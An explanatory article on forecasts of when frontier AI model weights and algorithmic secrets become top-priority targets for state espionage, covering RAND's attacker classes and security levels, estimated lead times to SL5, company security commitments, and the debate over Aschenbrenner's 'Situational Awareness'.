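# Forecasts of When Frontier AI Models Become Priority Targets for State Espionage

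## What it means for model weights to be a priority target

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, keeps them in files that can take up terabytes of storage, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model. Security researchers and AI forecasters have therefore tried to estimate when foreign governments will want a copy badly enough to mount the largest espionage operations they can. Some say governments already do, others give dates as late as about 2030, and some decline to name a year. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve and what foreign governments want, and partly because they often use the same words for different events.

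### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organization. The report is about frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Training one takes vast computing power, a huge amount of text and other data, and many unpublished techniques. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that training, so a thief who has them can skip it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for about twelve trillion words of output.

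RAND listed only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure that exists before training begins. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

Running one copy of a stolen model is cheap, but a state that wanted to use it for weapons research or hacking would probably need to run a great many copies at once, which takes data centers. It would also need engineers who can operate an unfamiliar system, code that spreads the model efficiently over many chips, and tools that let it act on a computer as well as answer questions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts software methods like these among a developer's valuable secrets, and a thief who takes only the weights may have to reinvent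 some of them. The stolen copy also doesn't improve while the developer trains its next model, so it loses value as fast as the field advances.

The targets are the closed models of a few companies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so there is no need to steal them.

### Weights, secrets and answers

A state that wants to catch up in AI can also target a company's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights and include new architectures, training recipes and ways of preparing data. Such methods matter because they let a developer get more from the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

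A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and skilled staff to apply a stolen training method. The method can then improve every later model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that grew with each generation of models. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

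Weights and secrets also differ in how hard they are to guard. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimates that a frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, while a damaging share of a month's best ideas would fit in one kilobyte. (Dean calls this a factor of a million, but the figures make it two billion.) Dean also estimated that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company had fairly broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. On that view, even a fairly amateur effort might obtain important secrets, so a forecast about secrets should carry an earlier date than one about weights.

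Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which transfers some of its abilities without anyone having to break in and take the weights. Developers often use it legitimately on their own models. In September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the practice to late 2024 at the latest and describes the Chinese government as likely aware of it. Because the accusation is against companies, it is weak evidence about whether any intelligence service has orders to take weights. Phrases like "China is copying American AI" make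 it easy to confuse distillation by companies with theft of weights by a state, and RAND's 2024 report adds to the confusion by listing distillation among the ways of attacking weights.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), from amateurs at OC1 to the most capable states at OC5. Each class has a matching security level (SL) meant to stop it.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Budget | Duration | Matching level |
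|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | 1 | up to $1,000 | several days | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | 1 | up to $10,000 | several weeks | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access | 10 | up to $1 million | several months | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 | up to $10 million | one year | SL4 |
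| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | up to $1 billion | several years | SL5 |

These are rough points on a continuous scale. The budgets cover only the operation itself and exclude what the attacker already has, which for a major state includes infrastructure and access built up over decades.

The security levels are loosely defined, so two writers who mention SL5 may mean different degrees of security. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can likely thwart most standard state operations, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach for everyone, and a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities came only in August 2026, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would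 hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Dean keeps the five levels but counts a company as having reached one only if it would have a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who was trying to take the weights in under two months.

### From spying to a top priority

Foreign states spy on AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, describes OpenAI hiring from the CIA and Anthropic recruiting intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. None of this shows that model weights are a priority target, since they could still rank tenth or fiftieth among the things a foreign intelligence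 service wants.

For model weights, becoming a priority target means moving from OC4 (standard operations) to OC5 (top-priority operations), which involve ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, and it cites a press report that American agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone. These powers can carry out only a handful of top-priority operations. At the maximum budget for each class, one top-priority operation costs as much as a hundred standard ones, or about a year's worth. A standard operation against OpenAI would make headlines if it came to light, but it would be one of many that year for the service behind it. To become a top priority, weights have to displace something that a government already wants very much, which depends as much on that government's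 other worries as on how good the models are.

A state may be able to steal model weights for less than it is willing to spend. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, considers that well short of what is needed against a capable state attacker, according to Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This gives some reason to doubt the exact grade but less reason to doubt the general picture, because Anthropic said in its own August risk report that its safeguards could not handle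 state attackers who use newly discovered software flaws.

If the assessments are about right, an ordinary OC4 operation might be enough to steal the weights. A government could rank them first among its targets and still send only a hundred people, because it would not need a thousand. It could also steal them without ranking them especially high. As long as the weights are easy to steal, the size of an operation is a poor guide to their priority, and a successful theft would not settle whether they had become a top priority.

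### Five events that a forecast may date

"When will weights become a priority target?" can be a question about any of these:

1. The weights become valuable enough. Some model acquires an ability that would justify a top-priority operation, whether or not any government has noticed. The ability that a forecaster has in mind is the capability condition. One candidate is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.
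2. A government orders a top-priority operation.
3. Its agents or hackers make an attempt.
4. An attempt succeeds, and the state has a working copy.
5. The public learns of it.

In an invented case, a company trains a model in 2027 that can do most of its research, and from then on the model's weights would be worth a billion dollars to a rival government. That government's leaders are slow to believe this and don't order the theft until 2029. Their intelligence service first tries in 2030 and fails, then steals the weights of a later model in 2032. The company notices nothing, and the theft becomes public when a defector tells a newspaper in 2037.

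Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster had said that weights would become a top-priority target in 2027, and another had said 2032. Both may have expected exactly the same history, but the first had the start of that history in mind and the second had the theft in mind. A skeptic who said in 2035 that no state had ever stolen a frontier model's weights would have been wrong, even though the whole public record supported the claim.

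The long silence at the end of the story is realistic. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, and even weaker evidence that nobody has tried.

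The five events may also happen outside the listed sequence. A top-priority operation takes years, so a government that expects the decisive model in 2029 has reason to order the operation in 2026, when the weights it could take are not yet worth such an effort. Anyone who dates the order by when the capability appears will then be late by the full preparation time. The first event is the only one of the five that outsiders can estimate mainly from open information, by testing what models can do. The order leaves no public trace unless someone leaks it.

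### The dates on offer

The earliest answer is that weights are already a priority target. It rests on reports like Constantin's, which are evidence of spying but don't show whether any state has committed its largest resources to weights. Dean's scenario gives a date for a successful theft, with China stealing the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The same supplement reports strong consensus, in an anonymous poll of security professionals, that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dates around 2030 are often deadlines like this, so someone who expects a theft before 2030 may well expect it in 2027.

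In its 2024 report, RAND doesn't give a year when model weights will become a priority target. It ties the protection a model needs to what the model can do, and urges companies to start investing in security immediately in case capabilities rise quickly over the next few years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are even more reserved. They describe what it would take to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker, and leave companies to judge which secrets are worth protecting.

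## Security reports: which models need protection, and by when

Security researchers have written the most detailed studies of how a state might steal model weights, but their timelines are about defense. They estimate the security lead time, which is how long a company would need to move from one security level to another. Readers then subtract the lead time from a forecast date for dangerous AI to find when the company should start. This is a reasonable way to plan, but the result is easy to mistake for a prediction about what foreign governments will do.

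### How RAND made its 2024 study

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Six were government national security staff who specialize in information security, and six came from the security industry. The rest were four AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

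The team listed 38 kinds of attack, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. It included an attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then scored how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and debated the draft scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a rough center of opinion, not true averages.

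Eight of the 38 attacks got the lowest score for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates (OC1 to OC3) but a higher one for states. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still be vulnerable to an intelligence service. The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, so the scores most relevant to state espionage are the least certain.

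The scores are based on the assumption that the attacker wants to steal model weights. Each one estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic protection. The estimate includes the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk, but only if the attack is necessary to steal the weights. An expert could therefore give a top-priority operation a 5 for every attack while believing that no government would order one for a decade. Even careful scores of this kind can't show what an adversary intends. The same is true of RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic secrets, which lists 44 kinds of attack.

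### Which models need protection

RAND's levels don't specify how much security a given model needs. According to RAND, that depends on the model's abilities, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get comparable ones elsewhere. For example, there is much less reason to protect a model that can help design a weapon once an equally capable model is free to download.

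How long a model needs protection depends on what the thief wants it for. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the RAND study's first author separates two worries. If the worry is economic competition between countries, it is some comfort that the stolen model loses value over time, though Nevo thinks the theft could still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a better model a few months later doesn't help, because the stolen one can still be used that way.

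Others have since tied particular abilities to particular security levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation.

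The SL5 Task Force calls for a higher security level under nearly the same capability condition. This nonprofit effort brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Its first draft of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), names a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

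The recommended levels differ because the expected attackers differ. SL4 is meant to stop standard state operations, but a model that automates AI research is the most likely target of a top-priority one. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, but it suggests a level that RAND did not design for those states' largest operations. Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, for example, their companies would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

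### The five-year estimate

People often cite RAND for the claim that SL5 takes about five years. Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, already cited RAND on this in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* in February 2024, when only an interim version of the study was out. He said RAND suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, but that he didn't know enough to say whether this was right.

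The wording in RAND's final study is looser than citations of it suggest. RAND writes that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It gives five years as an example, without showing a calculation, and concludes only that some of the work may require years. The figure is good evidence that well-informed people were thinking in years rather than months, but it is not a sound basis for a schedule.

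RAND also estimates that in about a year, a company that made security a priority could carry out most of a list of urgent measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. A company that did everything on the list would still be well short of SL5.

### Shorter lead times since 2025

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed that the White House lead a two-to-three-year national effort covering chips, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The government would first build small prototypes that run finished models, then full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The aim was to make SL5 available, whether or not anyone used it immediately. Nevo also wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to protect them.

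The SL5 Task Force was working to a similar schedule. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart said that the group wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, but argued that the work needed to happen in one to two. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late". She didn't explain that figure, but it is consistent with the five years in RAND's example. She also said that human-level AI might be less than two years away, which would put it before mid-2027, about five years after a 2022 start.

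By March 2026 the target date was 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote that keeping even this date possible "requires starting now", because companies must plan buildings, hardware and staff vetting years ahead. After ten months of work, the target was roughly unchanged or up to a year and a half later.

The Task Force bases its urgency on forecasts of AI progress. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one to two years from building its own successor. They infer that states would have strong incentives to steal or sabotage such systems. The inference is plausible, but it is based on how valuable the models would be and includes no evidence that a foreign government has ordered theft or sabotage. If OpenAI's forecast slipped by five years, the case for 2028 would weaken even if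 China and Russia had not changed their plans.

### A worked example

Suppose a state makes a top-priority attempt in February 2027, the month of the theft in the *AI 2027* scenario. To be ready in time, a company would have to start preparing no later than February 2027 minus the lead time. The last column shows when the same work would end if it began in December 2026.

| Lead time | Where the figure comes from | Latest start for February 2027 | Finished if begun in December 2026 |
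|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | RAND (2024), for most urgent measures, well short of SL5; also the fastest pace Thiergart wanted for SL5 | February 2026 | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Nevo's lower figure | February 2025 | December 2028 |
| 3 years | Nevo's upper figure and Thiergart's outer limit | February 2024 | December 2029 |
| 5 years | RAND's example | February 2022 | December 2031 |

With a three-year lead time, the starting date passed before RAND published its full study. With a five-year lead time, it passed before ChatGPT was released. Only the one-year row puts the start in 2026, and for SL5 its lead time is a hope rather than an estimate.

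Given the table, a forecaster who expects an attempt in 2027 can be nearly certain that SL5 won't be in place to stop it. Any disagreement about that year is then about what the attacker wants and whether weaker defenses hold. The table doesn't change how likely an attempt in February 2027 is.

### What the companies can stop

For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The company's 2025 policy defined the security part of ASL-3 as being "highly protected against non-state attackers". A revision that year widened the group of insiders whom the standard doesn't cover. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. Anthropic's August 2026 admission that it could not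 handle state attackers with newly discovered software flaws is consistent with ASL-3's focus on non-state attackers.

The SL4 recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For the stage of automated AI research, the company plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to reach a particular security level. This is weaker than its earlier commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

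That stage may be close. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it was seeing signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. That falls short of declaring the threshold crossed. If it were crossed, and if the outside assessments are right, Anthropic would be recommending SL4 for the industry without having reached it.

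Two of its competitors had promised less in 2025. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Outsiders have given similar grades for almost three years:

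- In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3.
- In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower.
- In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3.
- In December 2026, the assessments reported by the *Financial Times* placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

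These grades are rough judgments by different people, made mostly without access to the companies' systems. The graders may agree partly because the field is small and they have been part of the same conversations. The companies have spent more on security. Ladish says Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024. Still, if the grades are even roughly right, the leading companies gained less than one level in nearly three years. Reaching SL5 by 2029 would mean gaining two levels in about the same time, and the higher levels are much harder to reach.

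### Does "start now" follow?

Whether companies should start work on SL5 now depends on when a state is likely to try to steal the weights, as well as on how long the work takes. The usual argument for starting now is that SL5 takes years and a state may want the weights within years, which is too imprecise about the timing of an attempt. If SL5 takes three years, work that begins in December 2026 ends in December 2029, and work that begins a year later ends in December 2030. If a state makes a single decisive attempt, the earlier start makes a difference only if that attempt comes in 2030. In 2028 neither schedule would be finished, and by 2033 both would be. The case for starting now therefore requires that an attempt in about 2030 be reasonably likely, and that estimate has to come from somewhere other than a security report.

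The argument is stronger than this for two reasons. A state that stole a model in 2028 would probably also want its successor in 2030, so protection would still be useful after an early theft. The lead time is also uncertain, and a company that plans on three years may not learn that it needs five until it does the work.

Some of the work also can't be hurried later. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterward, and is sometimes the only way to get it. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar point about chips. Their security features take years to develop, so a company that wants to influence a design has to talk to the manufacturer before the design is settled. They propose doing the slow work in advance and leaving the disruptive measures until a company decides it needs them,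 at which point it should be able to reach SL5 within six months. This is much easier to defend than demanding SL5 today, because it makes sense even if the probability of an attack around 2030 is modest, and it defers most of the cost.

A company can't see a foreign government's orders, so it will have to switch to SL5 when it notices that its models have reached some threshold. By then, a government that saw the threshold coming might already have recruited an employee.

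The most serious objection is that SL5 may be unattainable for a model in daily use. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. Its SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model, and RAND called for more research on protecting the weights during that use. Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

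In August 2026, RAND published a design for secure SL5 data centers that it says could be built today with proven technology, a large change from its view in 2024. But these facilities would only run models that have already been trained, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit their general use. They could suit a model that a few government offices consult, but hardly a public chatbot. They are still only a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next steps.

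A company might not need to protect its public chatbot this well. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI takes over AI research, more of a frontier model's value will come from use inside the company and less from customers. The company could then sell weaker models from ordinary data centers and isolate the strongest. Companies already keep some models to themselves. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, including the stronger "Model 2". Isolating the strongest model would answer much of the objection, since a rival government would want that model most.

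But research is hard to isolate too. Researchers change their code constantly, and the fixed software in RAND's design would prevent that. The Task Force's draft is more flexible, but it would still let only tested and signed code run near the weights, confine each secure enclave to one building, and require staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. These restrictions would slow a company's research when a few months' lead might be worth more than ever.

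Few companies will volunteer for that. Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and that companies spending heavily on security fall behind competitors that don't. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company's leaders could accept the whole argument for starting now and still wait for their competitors to go first.

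## The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness": weights matter once AI can do AI research

Security reports leave open when a state is likely to come for the weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an answer in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His argument about espionage has five premises:

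1. It is plausible that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027.
2. A company with such a model can run millions of copies of it and make AI research go perhaps ten times faster.
3. Anyone who steals the weights can do the same.
4. Foreign governments will come to see this.
5. AI will then become the first priority of every intelligence agency in the world.

Premises 1 to 3 concern when the weights become valuable enough to justify a top-priority operation, and premises 4 and 5 concern when a government orders one. Aschenbrenner devotes a long chapter to each of premises 1 and 2 and a few paragraphs to premise 4.

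### How he gets to 2027

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first of those chapters, Aschenbrenner extends two trends. The computing power used to train frontier models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about ten a year, or 10,000 over the four years after GPT-4. His best guess was about 100,000, which requires spending on chips to grow faster than the trend.

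The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about that large, and he compared it to the step from a preschooler to a smart high schooler. Another step of that size, plus "unhobbling" (giving models tools, time to think and the ability to work alone for weeks), could produce something like an expert colleague. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but admitted the error bars were large.

The next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes what such a model would do for its owner. Aschenbrenner expected a leading company to have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. Because they would share limited computing power for experiments, a million times more researchers might make progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. He also sketched a slower version, in which models do over 90% of the research in 2027 or 2028 and progress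 becomes ten times faster in 2028 or 2029.

He worried most about the theft of a model like this just before the acceleration began. A Chinese lab that had been far behind could immediately use the stolen copies for AI research.

### Two clocks

Aschenbrenner gave separate timelines for weights and algorithmic secrets. He thought weights mattered little in 2024, because GPT-4 couldn't do AI research and stealing it without the recipe would not do much for China, but that they would matter enormously in three or four years. The secrets, in his view, were already at risk. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

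The secrets come first because people have to invent a model's methods before they can train it. If AGI arrives in 2027, employees may already know the main ideas behind it in 2025.

Aschenbrenner estimated that American companies' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. If a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to tripling computing power, two years are equivalent to multiplying it by about 10, and four years by about 100. The estimate therefore implies that American companies would be two to four years ahead in methods if they kept their secrets. In an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* he put the lead at two years, which supports only the bottom of the range. For comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold.

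He also valued secrets highly because AI companies were running out of internet text to train on, a problem he called the data wall. He expected them to need a new kind of training to get past it, and a rival without that method would be stuck no matter how many chips it had.

Ordinary industrial espionage would be enough for this even if China's leaders did not believe in AGI, and recruitment might be enough too. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a senior job.

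### How much depends on Beijing

Aschenbrenner thought there was still time to protect model weights because the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that its leaders were not yet convinced that AGI was coming and would be decisive.

 

Once they were convinced, he expected them to commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and possibly special forces, more than RAND assumes even for a top-priority operation. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights if that were its first priority, even after a private crash program to improve security.

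In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to take note as AI starts to automate software engineering and companies build trillion-dollar data centers. In an interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a 60-year-old official would conclude from a better coding assistant that superintelligence was near. Aschenbrenner called this "a really key question" and compared the moment to February 2020, when most people ignored the coronavirus weeks before governments shut down their countries. He left open whether governments would take notice two years before the acceleration or only once it was under way.

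Suppose *Situational Awareness* is right that AI can do AI research in 2027. If China's leaders see this coming two years ahead, they order a top-priority operation in 2025. If they wait until the acceleration is obvious, they give the order in 2028, and an operation that takes several years may not deliver anything until after 2030. *Winning Arms Races*, an essay on the blog Gwern.net, imagines the later case, in which Xi Jinping sees the mistake only after someone publicly demonstrates AGI. The two cases share the same AI forecast and differ only in a guess about what a few people in Beijing believe.

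SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American technology policy group, gives some evidence against the guess. It says China already had at least two national programs openly aiming at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. These programs show that the state takes AGI seriously as a research goal, but not that the leadership expects AGI within a few years. A government can fund fusion research without expecting fusion power that soon.

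### Andreessen: they are already inside

Aschenbrenner also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had fully penetrated every American AI company and was "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Andreessen thought China could do this easily, for example by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops.

Andreessen called this his own assumption and gave no evidence that it had happened. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reports that in March 2024 he was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less. Andreessen wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", then clarified that he didn't want the government to step in. He meant that closed development made no sense if the secrets were leaking anyway. His business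 partner Horowitz (2026) makes a similar case in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, dismissing the idea of keeping secrets as a delusion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes the companies as likely penetrated, by other powers as well as China, but treats this as a reason for much tighter security.

On secrets, Andreessen and Aschenbrenner nearly agree. They come apart in what they lead one to expect:

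- If Andreessen is right, Chinese companies should be able to use unpublished American methods almost as soon as Americans do, and any remaining gap should come from chips or from spies who don't share what they take. Espionage has no reason to surge when AI reaches some threshold. A real security crackdown should turn up many spies and devices, and Chinese progress should slow soon afterward.
- If Aschenbrenner is right, the effort should grow as Beijing becomes convinced, with larger and riskier operations aimed at the weights themselves. American companies that lock down in time should pull further ahead.

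Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, one of China's better models in 2024, reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Such a long delay is some evidence against Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads, though a shortage of chips could explain part of it.

Even if it is true, Andreessen's claim is also weak evidence that the labs are a priority target, because bribing a cleaner is cheap and a state might do it for a low-priority target too. He also mentioned research and code, not weights.

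The two also disagree about whether defense is possible. Aschenbrenner thought only a few dozen people at a company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge for years even though a single employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation.

### Is 2027 too early?

Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an August article for the national security site Lawfare, that the 2027 date rested on several leaps of faith. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

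Kannegieter first objected to the comparison of GPT-4 to a high schooler. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits, and no business could let it deal with customers unsupervised. Aschenbrenner had conceded that the comparison was flawed, and his argument can do without it. But the argument does require that another jump of the same size would be enough for AI to do AI research, which he considered a fairly straightforward job of reading papers, testing ideas and interpreting the results.

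Kannegieter replied that those tasks require reasoning about unfamiliar situations, and that language models can't reason. On a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. Aschenbrenner answered that models were responding without working through the problem first, and would do far better once they learned to reason at length. So far, Aschenbrenner has been closer to right. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, notes that reasoning models soon followed and that the best score on a graduate-level science test rose from 60% to 94%.

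Kannegieter and Aschenbrenner drew opposite conclusions from the data wall. Kannegieter cited a median estimate that good public text would run out by 2028, and complained that Aschenbrenner offered only faith that someone would solve the problem. Aschenbrenner granted that progress might stall there, but argued that models could learn much more from the same text, because they only skim a textbook while people learn from it by working through problems. If someone finds a way to do this, spies should want to steal the method.

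Kannegieter's last major objection was that models make things up. A research system that even occasionally fabricates results and builds on them soon becomes useless. Aschenbrenner mentioned hallucination only once in the essay. He could reply that such errors are unusually easy to catch in AI research, because a false result tends to fail in the next experiment, and that he expected models to learn to check their own work. These points suggest that models will improve, but not that they will do so by 2027.

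Kannegieter argued that even a ten-year delay in AGI would be enough to change what governments should do, and would still put AGI well ahead of the average forecast of AI researchers, who gave even odds of automating work like their own by about 2060. A ten-year delay would move the date when model weights become a priority target to about 2037. It would have much less effect on when algorithmic secrets become one, since a method that triples the value of every chip is worth stealing even if AGI is decades away.

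Aschenbrenner doubted 2037 in particular because spending on AI was growing at a rate that couldn't last beyond trillion-dollar data centers. He thought AGI would probably come during this burst of growth or else take much longer.

### Would stolen weights erase a lead?

Aschenbrenner wrote that if China stole a model that could do AI research, any American lead would vanish. His own account of the acceleration gives a reason to doubt this. If computing power for experiments is the main limit on automated researchers, a country that stole the model but had only a tenth as many chips as the United States would catch up on the day of the theft and then start falling behind again.

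Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that fits this picture. Under this strategy, China accepts that it will trail in computing power for about ten years, and uses smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap in models to one or two years instead of four or five. Aschenbrenner wanted America to keep a lead of that size so that it would have time for safety work.

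He replies that China may not stay short of computing power. He notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and estimates that Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. China might also take fewer precautions and so move faster with the same model. Much of this disagreement is about chips and power plants, which outsiders can at least partly observe.

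Patel raised three other points in the interview. One was that Chinese companies use different hardware because of export controls, so they would have to rewrite code to run a stolen model. Aschenbrenner answered that weights are the finished product, like an exact replica of an atomic bomb. This doesn't address the hardware difference, but he could have added that a model able to replace AI engineers could help rewrite the code.

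Patel also asked whether the real advantage was the intuition of a few brilliant researchers, which can't be stolen like a file. Aschenbrenner thought the important ideas could be explained in a one-hour call, and that Chinese companies already had the engineering skill to use them. The objection applies mainly to stolen secrets, because a stolen model that can do a researcher's job would have much of that intuition itself.

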